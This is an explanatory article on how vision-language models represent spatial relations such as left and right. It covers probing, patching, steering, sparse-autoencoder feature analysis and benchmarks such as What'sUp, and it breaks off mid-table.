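# How vision-language models encode spatial relations, and how controlled changes to prompts test it

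## What it means for a model to encode a spatial relation

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes both images and text as input. The most familiar kind generates a written reply to a user's photograph and question. Many such questions concern spatial relations, such as whether one object is left of, above or behind another, and VLMs still often get them wrong. To find out why, researchers examine the numbers a model computes between receiving the image and producing the reply. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes as the study of how a model computes its behaviour. It requires access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence on spatial relations comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

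A user might show a vision-language model a photograph of a mug and a plate on a table, with the mug on the viewer's left, and ask, "Is the mug to the left or right of the plate?"

### From the photograph to the word "left"

The model first cuts the photograph into small square patches. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained models on images of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches. The mug covers a few patches towards the left of this grid and the plate a few towards the right.

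The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. Its layers let each patch take in information from other patches, so a vector can represent part of a mug rather than just a white area. The encoder treats a patch in nearly the same way wherever it lies, so it also needs a position code for each one. In the open model Qwen2.5-VL, this code depends on the patch's row and column (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*). Most developers start from an encoder pretrained on a separate task. Brown and colleagues note that some recent models skip the encoder and feed the patches straight into the language model.

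A small network called the connector then projects the encoder's vectors into the format the language model takes as input, producing visual tokens. In Qwen3-VL, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token, so a grid of 256 patches would yield 64 tokens. The model also adds features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, so image information keeps arriving after the first layer. Otherwise the parts are fairly separable. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) swapped one vision encoder for another while keeping the rest of the pipeline identical.

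The language model inside a VLM is its language backbone. It receives one long sequence, usually with the visual tokens first and the tokens of the question after them. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, the vector that the model holds for that token at that point. A layer changes a hidden state by adding to it:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, then updates each token's hidden state separately. Because each layer adds its output to the existing state, information added early can still be readable many layers later, even if no later step uses it.

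Token order also matters. When the question comes after the image, the visual tokens cannot use information from it, though the question tokens can use information from the image. The visual tokens for the mug-and-plate photograph therefore have the same hidden states whichever object the question is about.

At the last token before the reply, the backbone computes a score for every word in its vocabulary. For a left-right question, two of these scores are of interest, and researchers often work with their difference:

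margin = score("left") − score("right")

A positive margin favours "left". The margin is more sensitive than the reply, because a change inside the model can raise the score for "right" without raising it enough to change the reply. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, found such effects when they inserted location information into the hidden states of ten VLMs.

CLIP-style models have separate encoders for images and text, and no language backbone to generate a reply. To test one on the photograph, a researcher supplies two captions, "a mug to the left of a plate" and "a mug to the right of a plate", and checks which caption's vector is more similar to the image's vector. *NeoMME* (2026) notes that separate encoders let a system index images in advance but allow very little interaction between image and text. The image vector therefore has to contain the layout before it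 is compared with any caption. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that small models of this type, trained on artificial one-dimensional scenes, still learned the left-right relation and extended it to pairs of objects they had not seen in training. LLaVA-1.5 connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model, as *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes, so a weakness in CLIP's image vectors may also carry over to a model that answers in words.

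### Two locations and two roles

In the question about the mug and the plate, the mug is the target, the object the model must locate, and the plate is the reference, the landmark used to locate it. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) uses these terms for what linguists call figure and ground. It splits the task into two computations: finding where the two objects are and assigning each its role.

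Both are necessary. Suppose the mug sits in column 4 of the patch grid and the plate in column 11. The mug is to the left. Now move the plate to column 2 and leave the mug alone: the mug is to the right, although nothing about the mug has changed. The location of one object can never settle the relation. Nor can the two locations by themselves, because "Is the plate to the left or right of the mug?" has the opposite answer for the same photograph. What fixes the answer is a signed difference:

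column of target − column of reference

If the result is negative, the answer is "left". Swapping the objects' positions reverses the sign, and so does swapping their roles in the question, so doing both restores the original answer.

The visual tokens can hold the locations, but they cannot mark the mug as the target, because their hidden states do not depend on the question. The roles of target and reference must enter at the question tokens or later. A model could therefore locate both objects correctly and still fail. Cui, Yang and colleagues swapped the two objects in the wording of left-right and up-down questions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B had answered wrongly. In 64 to 93% of these cases, the model gave the same relation after the swap. The models may have failed to tie the relation to its two roles. They may also have misplaced the objects, or ignored the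 reference and answered from the half of the image containing the target. The swap does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Encoded, used, correct

Suppose the model correctly replies "left" to the original question. We can't tell from this reply alone whether the model's hidden states contain the layout of the scene, or whether that layout influenced the reply.

A model encodes a spatial relation if someone can read from its hidden states either the relation itself or the two locations that determine it. The model uses the encoded relation if changing that information changes its reply in the predicted way. For example, editing the hidden states to place the mug on the right should change the reply to "right". The reply is correct if it matches the photograph. These properties don't always occur together.

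| Encoded? | Used? | Correct? | What happens with the mug and the plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The layout determines the reply, which matches the photograph. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The hidden states contain the layout, but the model favours "left" regardless, and the mug happens to be on the left. |
| Yes | No | No | The same habit meets a photograph with the mug on the right. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The layout determines the reply with the wrong sign, so a mug on the left yields "right". |
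| Wrongly | Yes | No | The hidden states place the mug on the wrong side, and the reply follows them. |
| No | No | Yes | The model guesses and is lucky. |

Models sometimes answer spatial questions out of habit. Song and colleagues gave written descriptions of artificial scenes to the language backbones of two LLaVA models. Both chose "left" or "above" nearly every time, so they scored 50%. They scored 0% when the test also required the right answer after the objects had swapped places, or after they had swapped roles in the question.

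A model's correct answers can also come from habit rather than from the image. One way to check is to ask the same question with a blank image. Cui, Yang and colleagues found that 93.2% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's wrong left-right answers matched its answer to a blank image, as did 62.5% of its correct ones. When a correct answer matches, we can't tell from the reply alone whether the photograph affected it.

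A model can also give wrong answers because it uses what it encodes. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B two-choice questions about photographs, then repeated the questions with a plain grey image. Left-right accuracy fell from 82% to 49%, about chance, so the correct answers had depended on the photograph. Front-back accuracy was 31% with the photograph and 45% with the grey image, so depth information from the photograph evidently influenced the answers, but in the wrong direction.

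The gap between having information and using it also appears in behaviour. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, Zhang and Lu (2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B for the starting state of a scene, such as how one object stood relative to another, and separately for the state after a series of described changes. The model reported the starting state correctly in 100 of 160 cases, but got the final state wrong in 50 of those 100. When they wrote the starting state into the prompt, the model solved all 50. This is indirect evidence about encoding, since Zhang and Lu mostly compared replies rather than hidden states. The gap was smaller in the larger Qwen3.5-27B, which got the final state wrong in 11 of the 96 cases where it reported the starting state correctly.

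### How researchers test for encoding and use

Most of the internal evidence comes from four techniques. All of them treat a hidden state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions, called features, represent concepts such as "further to the right". Researchers find features using labelled examples or a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large set.

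A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from hidden states. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the idea in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. For the mug and the plate, a researcher would collect hidden states from many photographs, label each "left" or "right", fit a weighted sum of the numbers in the state to predict the label, and test it on new photographs. High accuracy shows that the property is linearly decodable, but not that the model uses it, because the probe is separate from the model and can pick up information that no later layer uses. The probe can also pick up a correlate, for instance if mugs stand to the left of plates in most of the photographs. A common check is to train the same probe on shuffled labels and see how much of the accuracy remains. Low accuracy does not show that the information is absent, because a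 more complex probe may recover what a linear one misses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the presence of information from its linear decodability.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ by a controlled change, an edit that alters one chosen factor and keeps the rest fixed. For example, the second photograph might swap the positions of the mug and plate. The researcher then copies the hidden states of chosen tokens at one layer from the second run into the first and lets the computation continue. If the reply changes from "left" to "right", the copied states carried something that affects the answer, but the change alone doesn't show what it was. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues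 (2026) asked Qwen2-VL-7B for the colour of a square in a given position. They patched only the last token, using a run with a different image and a different direction in the question. Up to layer 19 the patch had no effect. From layer 20 to 22 it transferred a position, and the model gave the colour of the square at that position in its own image. From layer 23 it transferred the answer itself, and the model gave the colour from the other run.

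Steering adds a chosen direction to a hidden state:

new state = old state + strength × direction

If adding a "further right" direction at the word "mug" moves the reply towards "right", the direction influences the answer. The size of the effect should be compared with a baseline, because any large change to a model's hidden states can disrupt its answers. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) steered 11 VLMs with directions for object location and reversed the model's preference in about 64% of cases (the median across models), compared with 29.5% for random directions of the same length. Even a clear effect over the baseline does not establish that the model ordinarily relies on that direction, since steering may change the answer by a route that Barez and colleagues would call unintended. When Liao and colleagues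 tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on above-below questions, a probe read the answer from its hidden states with 94% accuracy, while the model itself scored 59%. Amplifying the vertical direction raised the model's score by 21 points, but the same amplification gained 19 points with a grey image in place of the photograph, which suggests that most of the improvement did not depend on what the photograph showed.

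In ablation, a researcher removes a component, such as part of an attention layer, or subtracts a single direction from the hidden state, then measures how much accuracy falls. If left-right accuracy drops, the model needed what was removed, provided that the removal did not damage anything else. If accuracy holds, the model may still normally use what was removed, because it may have a second copy of the information or another route to the answer. A component or direction can also be necessary without carrying anything from the image. When Liao and colleagues removed the vertical direction, above-below accuracy fell to chance, but removing the photograph instead barely changed it (60% against 59%), so the drop alone does not show that the direction carried information about height from the image.

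## Ways of changing one thing in a spatial question or image

Controlled changes to a spatial question or image differ in how much they hold fixed. A good comparison changes as little as possible, because if two questions differ in ten respects, any of the ten could explain a difference between their hidden states. The table lists six changes for the photograph with the mug on the left, ordered roughly from loosest to tightest. The blank image comes last because it is a baseline that removes the layout instead of altering it.

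| Change | Example | What stays the same | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| General to spatial question | "What colour is the mug?" becomes "Is the mug to the left or right of the plate?" | The image | A colour becomes "left" |
| New instruction | "Answer in one word" becomes "Locate both objects, then answer" | The image and the question | Stays "left" |
| Relation word | "Is the mug to the left of the plate?" becomes "Is the mug to the right of the plate?" | The image, the objects and their roles | "Yes" becomes "no" |
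| Role reversal | "Is the mug to the left or right of the plate?" becomes "Is the plate to the left or right of the mug?" | The image and the set of words in the question | "Left" becomes "right" |
| Location swap or mirrored image | The mug and the plate trade places in the image | The question | "Left" becomes "right" |
| Blank image | A plain white or grey image replaces the photograph | The question | None, so accuracy should fall to chance |

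### What each change does inside the model

Replacing a general question with a spatial one leaves the visual tokens unchanged in any model that processes the image before the question. The hidden states of the question tokens and the last token should change, but some of that change may occur because the questions also differ in vocabulary, length, the number of objects they mention and the kind of reply they call for. A feature that responds to the word "left" would look the same as one that is active only for spatial questions, unless the comparison includes non-spatial sentences such as "Who left the mug here?"

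Changing the instruction does not change the correct reply, so a different reply must come from the wording. Hidden states should change from the instruction onwards, including those of the visual tokens if the instruction comes before the image. The new instruction also shifts the position of every later token and may change the format of the reply. Accuracy can therefore rise because the model follows the format better, even if it handles the layout in the same way. Some wrong answers also come from a loose reading of the question. For example, a model can locate three objects correctly and still take "between" in a broader sense than the test does. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026), a test of three-dimensional relations in rendered scenes, therefore includes a numeric definition of each relation in its prompts.

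Changing only the relation word should alter the hidden states at that word and at the tokens after it. In a CLIP-style model, it changes the caption's vector but not the image's. The results can be confounded because the model may have seen one relation word far more often in training, or may tend to answer "yes" whatever the question. *SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) found this tendency in long questions that chain several relations. GPT-5.4 was right on 80% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 59% of those whose answer was "no". For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 88% and 67%.

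Reversing the objects' roles avoids the vocabulary problem, because both questions contain the same words in a different order. The hidden states at "mug" and "plate" should change, since the objects have swapped roles, and subtracting one question's hidden states from the other's gives a difference vector that may point in the direction that represents the relation. However, the order of mention changes along with the roles. To separate the two, Song and colleagues also used questions of the form "Relative to the plate, is the mug on the left or right?", where the reference object comes first.

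A location swap changes where the objects are in the image but keeps the question identical, so any difference inside the model must start at the visual tokens. A second photograph may also differ in its shadows and the exact spacing of the objects, which a rendered scene can control. Mirroring the original photograph avoids the need for a second one, but it also reverses the background, the mug's handle and any lettering.

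A model that ignores the reference object can pass both location-swap and role-reversal tests if the two objects are in opposite halves of the image. Song and colleagues therefore included scenes with three objects in a row or column. In a row, for example, the middle object is to the right of one neighbour and to the left of the other, so a model cannot work out the answer from that object's location alone.

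Replacing the image with a blank one removes the objects as well as their spatial relation, so it can't isolate the effect of the relation. A blank image is also unlike most training images, so the model's default answer to it may differ from its default answer when a photograph is hard to interpret.

### Controls

Each of these changes can produce an effect for the wrong reason, and researchers use several controls to catch this.

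The usual control for steering is a random direction of equal size, which Kang and colleagues used. This control is fairly easy to beat because a random direction overlaps very little with any particular feature the model uses. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Song and colleagues averaged their random controls over five draws, which at least keeps the comparison from depending on a single draw.

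Changing the wrong axis is a stricter control, because it alters something the model does use. If changing left-right information affects answers for the reason the researcher thinks, making the same change to above-below information should not turn "left" into "right". Cui, Yang and colleagues mirrored the horizontal position codes in the vision encoders of several open models, and 99 to 100% of the answers changed on a selected set of left-right photographs. Mirroring the vertical codes also changed 38 to 60% of the answers. A count of changed answers alone would have made the vertical codes look important for left and right. But the test offered four relations to choose from, so the researchers could also see what the answers had changed to. The horizontal mirror produced the opposite relation in 72 to 95% of cases, while in the Qwen2.5-VL models the vertical mirror almost never did.

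The value of shuffled labels as a baseline for a probe depends on how researchers shuffle them. If each photograph gets a random label, the probe should score at chance on new photographs. But if researchers assign a random label to each object and keep it the same in every photograph, the probe can do well just by recognising the object. This second score is the more useful baseline when the same objects appear in the training and test sets.

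The simplest control for questions is a word-count baseline, a classifier that receives only the number of times each word occurs and nothing from the model. If it separates spatial from general questions as well as a probe does, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model encodes more than vocabulary. The same classifier performs at chance when two questions differ only in which object has which role, because their word counts are identical. Dan used a similar control for images, comparing a probe of the hidden states with a baseline that received only measurements from the 2D image.

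### What'sUp and COCO-spatial

Many of the experiments on spatial relations use photographs from the What'sUp benchmark, which Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) introduced in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* The benchmark has 820 photographs in 205 sets of four. Within a set, the two objects stay the same and only their relation changes. In about half of the photographs, an object is on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. In the rest, one object is in front of, behind, left of or right of another on a black tabletop. The researchers used a tripod and kept the lighting nearly constant. They also photographed unusual arrangements, such as a dog on a table, so that a model could not score well by guessing the usual one.

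For each photograph in What'sUp, a model had to choose among four captions that differed only in the preposition. Random guessing gives 25%, and people scored 100%. The best of the 18 models tested, a version of BLIP trained to answer questions about images, scored 47.8%. Averaged over What'sUp and two other benchmarks that the researchers built, this model scored 56%, the paper's headline figure, and people scored 99%.

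Because every pair of objects appears in every relation, the researchers could also give credit only when a model got both of two opposite photographs right, such as the mug on the table and the mug under it. Random guessing would succeed on 6.3% of these pairs. On the table-and-chair photographs, one CLIP model scored 30.3% on single images and 0.5% on pairs. A score that far below chance suggests that the model tends to give the same answers whatever the photograph shows, and the researchers found that some models chose the same one or two prepositions for every photograph. The BLIP model did better, with 57.8% on single images and 44.2% on pairs, but it got all four photographs of a set right only 1.9% of the time.

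The researchers used the same photographs to test whether CLIP's image vectors have a consistent direction from "under" to "on". If they do, the vector for a mug on a table, minus the vector for a mug under it, plus the vector for a bowl under the table, should land near the vector for a bowl on the table. Across four CLIP-style models, the photograph of the bowl on the table was the nearest of the four bowl photographs in only 9% of cases, compared with 61% in the same test with colours. The 9% is below the 25% expected by chance, probably because the result stays close to the vector for the bowl under the table, which was used to calculate it.

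A model can also score poorly because of the word used for the relation. Kamath, Hessel and Chang searched LAION-2B, a large collection of image captions used to train CLIP-style models, and found spatial prepositions in about 0.2% of captions. The word "background" alone appeared in 0.84%. When two CLIP models had to pick which of two objects was behind the other, they were right 52% of the time with captions that used "behind" and 67% with captions that used "in the background". So these models had at least some information about depth that they didn't use when the captions used "behind".

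COCO-spatial, from the same paper, is less controlled but shows everyday scenes. Its 2,687 images come from COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs. The researchers kept only images in which each object in the caption appears once and fills at least 3% of the image. An object in an ordinary photograph can be both above and to the left of another, so each image has just two captions with opposite relations, and random guessing scores 50%. Some captions place a single object in the left or right half of the image, and the others relate two objects. People scored 97.3%, and the best of the 18 models scored 71.0%.

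COCO-spatial supports role reversals but not location swaps, because it has no second photograph with the objects exchanged. Gains on it can also be misleading. Further training of a CLIP model on similar everyday images raised its COCO-spatial score from 47.4% to 63.9%, but its score on What'sUp, where only the relation changes between photographs, fell from 31.0% to 26.7%.

### Scoring questions in pairs

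In September 2026, Song and colleagues applied both paired tests to ten open VLMs with 4 to 14 billion parameters. A model passes a pair only if it answers both the original question and the changed version correctly. On synthetic scenes of coloured shapes, five models were perfect on single questions, role reversals and location swaps: InternVL3.5-8B, InternVL3.5-14B, Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Pixtral-12B. None of the five was perfect on the What'sUp photographs, where Pixtral-12B had the lowest scores of all ten models.

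| Model, on What'sUp | Single questions | Role-reversal pairs | Location-swap pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 96.32% | 94.30% | 92.23% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.31% | 89.17% | 88.49% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 88.85% | 81.03% | 78.31% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.35% | 75.15% | 72.57% |
| Pixtral-12B | 84.49% | 72.88% | 70.33% |

Paired scores can distinguish a model that always gives the same answer from one that guesses at random, which accuracy on single questions can't do. The LLaVA backbones that nearly always answered "left" or "above" are close to the first case. If the mug is on the left, a model that always says "left" answers the original question correctly but is wrong after a role reversal or a location swap, because either change reverses the correct answer. On a balanced test, it would get 50% of single questions right and 0% of pairs. Random guessing would also get about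 50% of single questions right, but it would pass about 25% of pairs.

The same reasoning applies to models that are mostly right. For a two-choice question, getting exactly one member of a pair right means giving the same reply to both versions. The share of pairs in which this happens follows from two of the published scores:

pairs with the same reply twice = 2 × (accuracy on single questions − score on pairs)

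Assuming that every reply was one of the two options, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral repeated its reply after a role reversal in 2 × (88.85 − 81.03), or 15.6%, of pairs. It passed 81.0% of pairs, and in the remaining 3.3% it changed its reply but was wrong both times. So about 70% of its wrong answers came from repeating its reply, and about 30% from consistently reversing the relation. Cui, Yang and colleagues found that repeated replies accounted for 64 to 93% of the wrong answers of three other models. These models seem to fail more often by not responding to the change in roles than by consistently reversing the relation.

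Song and colleagues also changed how the model received the same layout, replacing each synthetic image with a blank white one and a written description of the scene. Accuracy fell in all ten VLMs, from 100% to 94.7% in InternVL3.5-8B and from 99.2% to 63.8% in LLaVA-1.6-Mistral. A model that answers well from images may therefore struggle to work out the same relation from text.

All of these accuracy figures depend on the question format as well as the model. Pixtral-12B scored 100% on synthetic scenes when Song and colleagues asked it to choose between two relations. It scored 55% on scenes of coloured squares when Cui, Prakash and colleagues gave it a relation and asked which object fitted. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 100% on the same squares, so the task was not too hard for a model of that size. It makes sense to check that a model can do a task in a given format before looking inside it for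 the mechanism.

### How current models do on basic relations

The 2023 scores on What'sUp are out of date for models that answer in words. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, tested later models on the same table-and-chair photographs. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5%, OpenAI's o1 97.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 95.4% and GPT-4o 91.5%. The small open model Qwen2-VL-7B scored 98.3%. CLIP models of five sizes still scored between 26% and 31%, against 25% for guessing, and the larger ones did no better than the smaller ones.

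The newest models mostly appear on other benchmarks. *Space-X* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, November 2026) reports scores on the spatial-relation questions of BLINK, a set of fourteen visual tasks. Without added tools, Gemini 4 Argon scored 94.4%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 93.0%, GPT-6 Astra 90.9% and GPT-6 Sol 84.6%. These questions also cover relations other than left-right and above-below, so the scores are only a rough guide to how well the models handle either of those.

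*Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) divides the questions into finer types. On relative position, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.6% and GPT-5 90.4%. All three scored above 95% on questions about height. The 500 questions are spread over six types, so one question changes a score by about 1.2 points, and the order of these three models means little. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B matched GPT-5 on relative position, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose family appears in many of the internal studies, scored 78.3%.

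Current models can thus mostly, though not completely, handle basic relations in the image plane. Relations that depend on depth or on someone else's viewpoint are harder. The four models that Zhang, Tian and colleagues tested on BLINK scored only 53 to 60% on ViewSpatial, a benchmark of directions and orientations as seen from a camera or a person in the scene. Letting a model reason before it replies can greatly improve its answers about depth. In *Why Far Looks Up* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 61.3% on synthetic scenes in its default setting and 95.3% with reasoning enabled.

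In Dan's rendered scenes, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 76 to 86% at low reasoning effort. The questions covered which of two objects was closer or taller, whether two objects touched, whether one was between two others, and whether an object would fit through a gap. Dan balanced the scenes so that a shortcut based on the flat picture, such as comparing widths in pixels, was right exactly half the time. At the middle level of difficulty, GPT-5.5 answered 96% of questions correctly when the shortcut was right and 61% when it was wrong. All three models answered 99 to 100% correctly when given the objects' coordinates on the ground and a definition of each relation, so their errors came mainly from working out the layout from the picture.

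## Features that respond when questions turn spatial

Switching from general questions to spatial ones changes many things at once, but researchers can use it to see which of a model's features become more active, without deciding beforehand what to look for. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* with LLaVA-More, a VLM that connects a CLIP image encoder to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They used sparse autoencoders to find about a million features, then narrowed these to a small subset that they say "reliably encodes spatial relations".

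### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the model appears to represent many more than 4,096 concepts. Concepts therefore share numbers, which researchers call superposition, so a single number rarely has one clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to separate these concepts by rewriting each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set. The SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B have about 32,000 directions at each of 32 layers, or roughly a million in all.

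The first half of the network, the encoder, calculates how active each feature is:

activations = ReLU(encoder weights × hidden state + encoder bias)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive or active to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the hidden state from the activations:

reconstruction = decoder weights × activations + decoder bias

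Each feature has a column of decoder weights, which is its direction in hidden-state space. If feature 12 has an activation of 3, feature 700 has an activation of 1, and all the others are inactive, the reconstruction is three times direction 12, plus direction 700, plus the bias.

In the basic version, training makes the following loss as small as possible:

loss = (reconstruction error)² + λ × sum of activations

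The first term encourages accurate reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, encourages few active features. Without the second term, the network could spread every hidden state over thousands of directions that need not have any specific meaning. Naghashyar and colleagues used a Top-K version, which drops the penalty and keeps only the 50 largest activations for each token.

Unlike a linear probe, an SAE needs no labels, but researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature represents, and some features may not match any concept that people use. Naghashyar and colleagues also caution that SAEs do not break a model down completely and that the results can vary between training runs. Earlier, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* that SAE features in CLIP-style models were more likely than the models'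 own neurons to have a single meaning. Editing these features in CLIP's image encoder also changed what LLaVA wrote about an image.

### Finding features that multimodal training changed

Some spatial features do not depend on images. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that 3 to 5% of SAE features in text-only language models were selective for spatial content, such as compass directions or ranges of coordinates. To find features linked to vision, Naghashyar and colleagues looked for those that had changed when Llama was trained to process images. They used stage-wise model diffing, which Bricken and colleagues introduced in 2024. In this method, researchers train an SAE on one version of a model, continue training it on a later version, and compare the two sets of features.

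Naghashyar and colleagues took published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and continued training them on LLaVA-More's hidden states for 50,000 image-question pairs from VQAv2, a set of photographs with open-ended questions. Because training continues from the old directions, feature 15,870 at layer 7 should still be the same feature afterwards, and researchers can measure how far its direction has turned.

The researchers trained SAEs on text tokens only, visual tokens only, both, and both from a random start. The text-only SAEs left an average of 0.5% of the variation in the hidden states unexplained across layers, compared with 3.2 to 5.0% for the others. Their directions also stayed closest to Llama's, which makes the comparison more meaningful, so the researchers used these. Text tokens can contain information from the image through attention, but an SAE trained only on them may miss features that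 occur only at the visual tokens.

Two filters then picked out the features of interest. The first used the cosine similarity between a feature's old and new decoder directions, which is 1 if the direction has not turned at all and 0 if the two are perpendicular. The researchers kept the features in the lowest 25%. The second filter was a cutoff on what they call visual energy:

visual energy = average of (activation²) when the model answers questions about images

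Nearly half of the features had a visual energy of zero, so a cutoff just above zero removed them. About 5% of all features, or roughly 51,000, passed both filters.

Both filters are less strict than they may sound. A quarter of the features will always have the lowest cosine similarities, even if their directions have barely turned. In August 2026, much the same team, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), applied the method to LLaVA-More, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. In PaliGemma 2, the lowest quarter included every feature with a cosine similarity below 0.881. But when the researchers classified all of this model's features, 96.4% counted as preserved and only 3.4% as rotated, so most of the lowest quarter had not changed much.

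Some of the apparent change may also be noise. When Batra and colleagues trained the PaliGemma 2 SAEs twice, varying only the random seed and the order of the data, the two versions of a feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.93. The ten spatial features they went on to study were more stable, averaging 0.98.

Each VQAv2 example contains an image and a question, so a feature may be active because of either. Batra and colleagues acknowledge that visual energy alone does not separate these two causes.

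### Comparing general and spatial questions

To find spatial features among those that remained, Naghashyar and colleagues compared two sets of questions. The baseline was the whole validation set of VQAv2. The spatial set contained only the VQAv2 questions with a word such as "left", "right", "above" or "behind". For each feature, they calculated a firing frequency on both sets:

firing frequency = number of tokens on which the feature is active ÷ total number of tokens

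They then compared the two frequencies by subtracting one from the other, which gives the frequency gap, and by calculating an odds ratio. The odds are the number of tokens on which the feature is active divided by the number on which it is inactive:

odds ratio = odds on spatial questions ÷ odds on all questions

Suppose a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens in the full set and 0.9% of tokens in the spatial set. The frequency gap is 0.8 percentage points, and the odds ratio is (0.9 ÷ 99.1) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 99.9), or about 9.

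A feature active on very few tokens can have a high odds ratio despite a small gap, while a common feature can have a large gap but an odds ratio close to 1. Batra and colleagues required an odds ratio of at least 3 and a gap of at least 5 percentage points. The feature in the example would fail because its gap is too small. A feature that rose from 1% to 8% would pass, with a gap of 7 points and an odds ratio of 8.6.

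A feature that is active only on the word "left" would do well on this test, because every question in the spatial set contains a word like it. To remove such features, Naghashyar and colleagues took the image-question pairs on which each feature was most active and replaced the questions with a neutral prompt, such as "Describe the positions of objects in the image." They kept only the features that stayed active.

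This filter rules out features that depend on a particular direction word. However, the replacement prompt is still about positions, so a feature that is active whenever the topic is the layout of a scene would pass. Batra and colleagues later used five prompts without direction words, but all five concerned arrangement, such as "Describe how the items are arranged." A feature passed if it remained active on at least one of the five, and about 60% of the candidates did. For features related to reading text in images, they used plainer prompts such as "Describe this image." Using those for the spatial features too would have been a stricter test.

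In LLaVA-More, 711 features passed every filter. To label each feature, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini up to five of the examples that activated it most and asked for a one-sentence description. They then checked whether GPT-4o-mini could use the description to tell further activating examples from random VQAv2 questions. Its description of one layer 16 feature, "facing direction relations", scored 0.8 out of 1. A good score doesn't show that the feature distinguishes facing towards an object from facing away from it, because random questions are fairly easy to tell apart from questions about which way something faces.

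### Tracing the features back to attention heads

If these features depend on the image, attention must bring information from the visual tokens to the text tokens. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Naghashyar and colleagues looked for the heads that contribute most to each spatial feature.

Activation patching could answer this, but it requires a separate run of the model for every head. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates the effects of all the heads at once. The researchers ran LLaVA-More normally and then again with every visual token replaced by an average visual token, which removes what is specific to the image. They also calculated a gradient, which gives the change in the feature's strength for a small change in each number in a head's output. The estimated effect of a head is then:

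estimated effect = (head's output in the altered run − head's output in the normal run) · gradient

If one number in the output falls by 0.5 and its gradient is 2, that number contributes −1 to the estimate. The researchers did the calculation twice, once with the gradient from the normal run and once in the opposite direction with the gradient from the altered run. The estimate is approximate because it assumes the feature's strength changes in a straight line between the two runs.

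Both versions gave the highest scores to a small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers. Head 1 in layer 13 (L13H1) was among the top three for an "in front of" feature at layer 15 and an "at the back of" feature at layer 20. For questions about whether one object was on top of another, L13H1 attended to the relevant parts of the image, while low-scoring heads did not.

L13H1 can't explain all the spatial features. The "above" feature that mattered most for accuracy is at layer 7, too early for a head in layer 13 to affect it. The heads with the highest scores for that feature were in layers 0 to 6.

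It is also unclear whether L13H1 carries spatial information specifically. Using the average visual token, like using a blank image, removes the objects as well as their layout, so a head that only brings in the identity of the objects could also score high. Naghashyar and colleagues found that the same heads attended to salient objects and attributes when the prompt was not about spatial relations. As Batra and colleagues explain, the scores also ignore the sign of each effect, so a head with a high score could either strengthen or weaken the feature.

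### Removing the features

Naghashyar and colleagues then tested whether LLaVA-More needs the spatial features to answer correctly. They removed one feature at a time by subtracting its direction from the hidden states of the text tokens:

new state = old state − (old state · direction) × direction

The direction has length 1, so the new state has no component left along it. The visual tokens stayed as they were.

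The researchers measured accuracy on VSR (Visual Spatial Reasoning), a dataset that Liu, Emerson and Collier published in 2023. Each item pairs an image with a caption about how two objects relate, and the model judges whether the caption is true. The captions cover dozens of relations, and the researchers tested each feature on captions with the relation it seemed to represent. They also measured accuracy on general yes/no questions from VQAv2 to check whether removing a feature caused wider damage.

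| Relation | Layer | VSR, main text | VSR, appendix | General questions | VSR captions tested |
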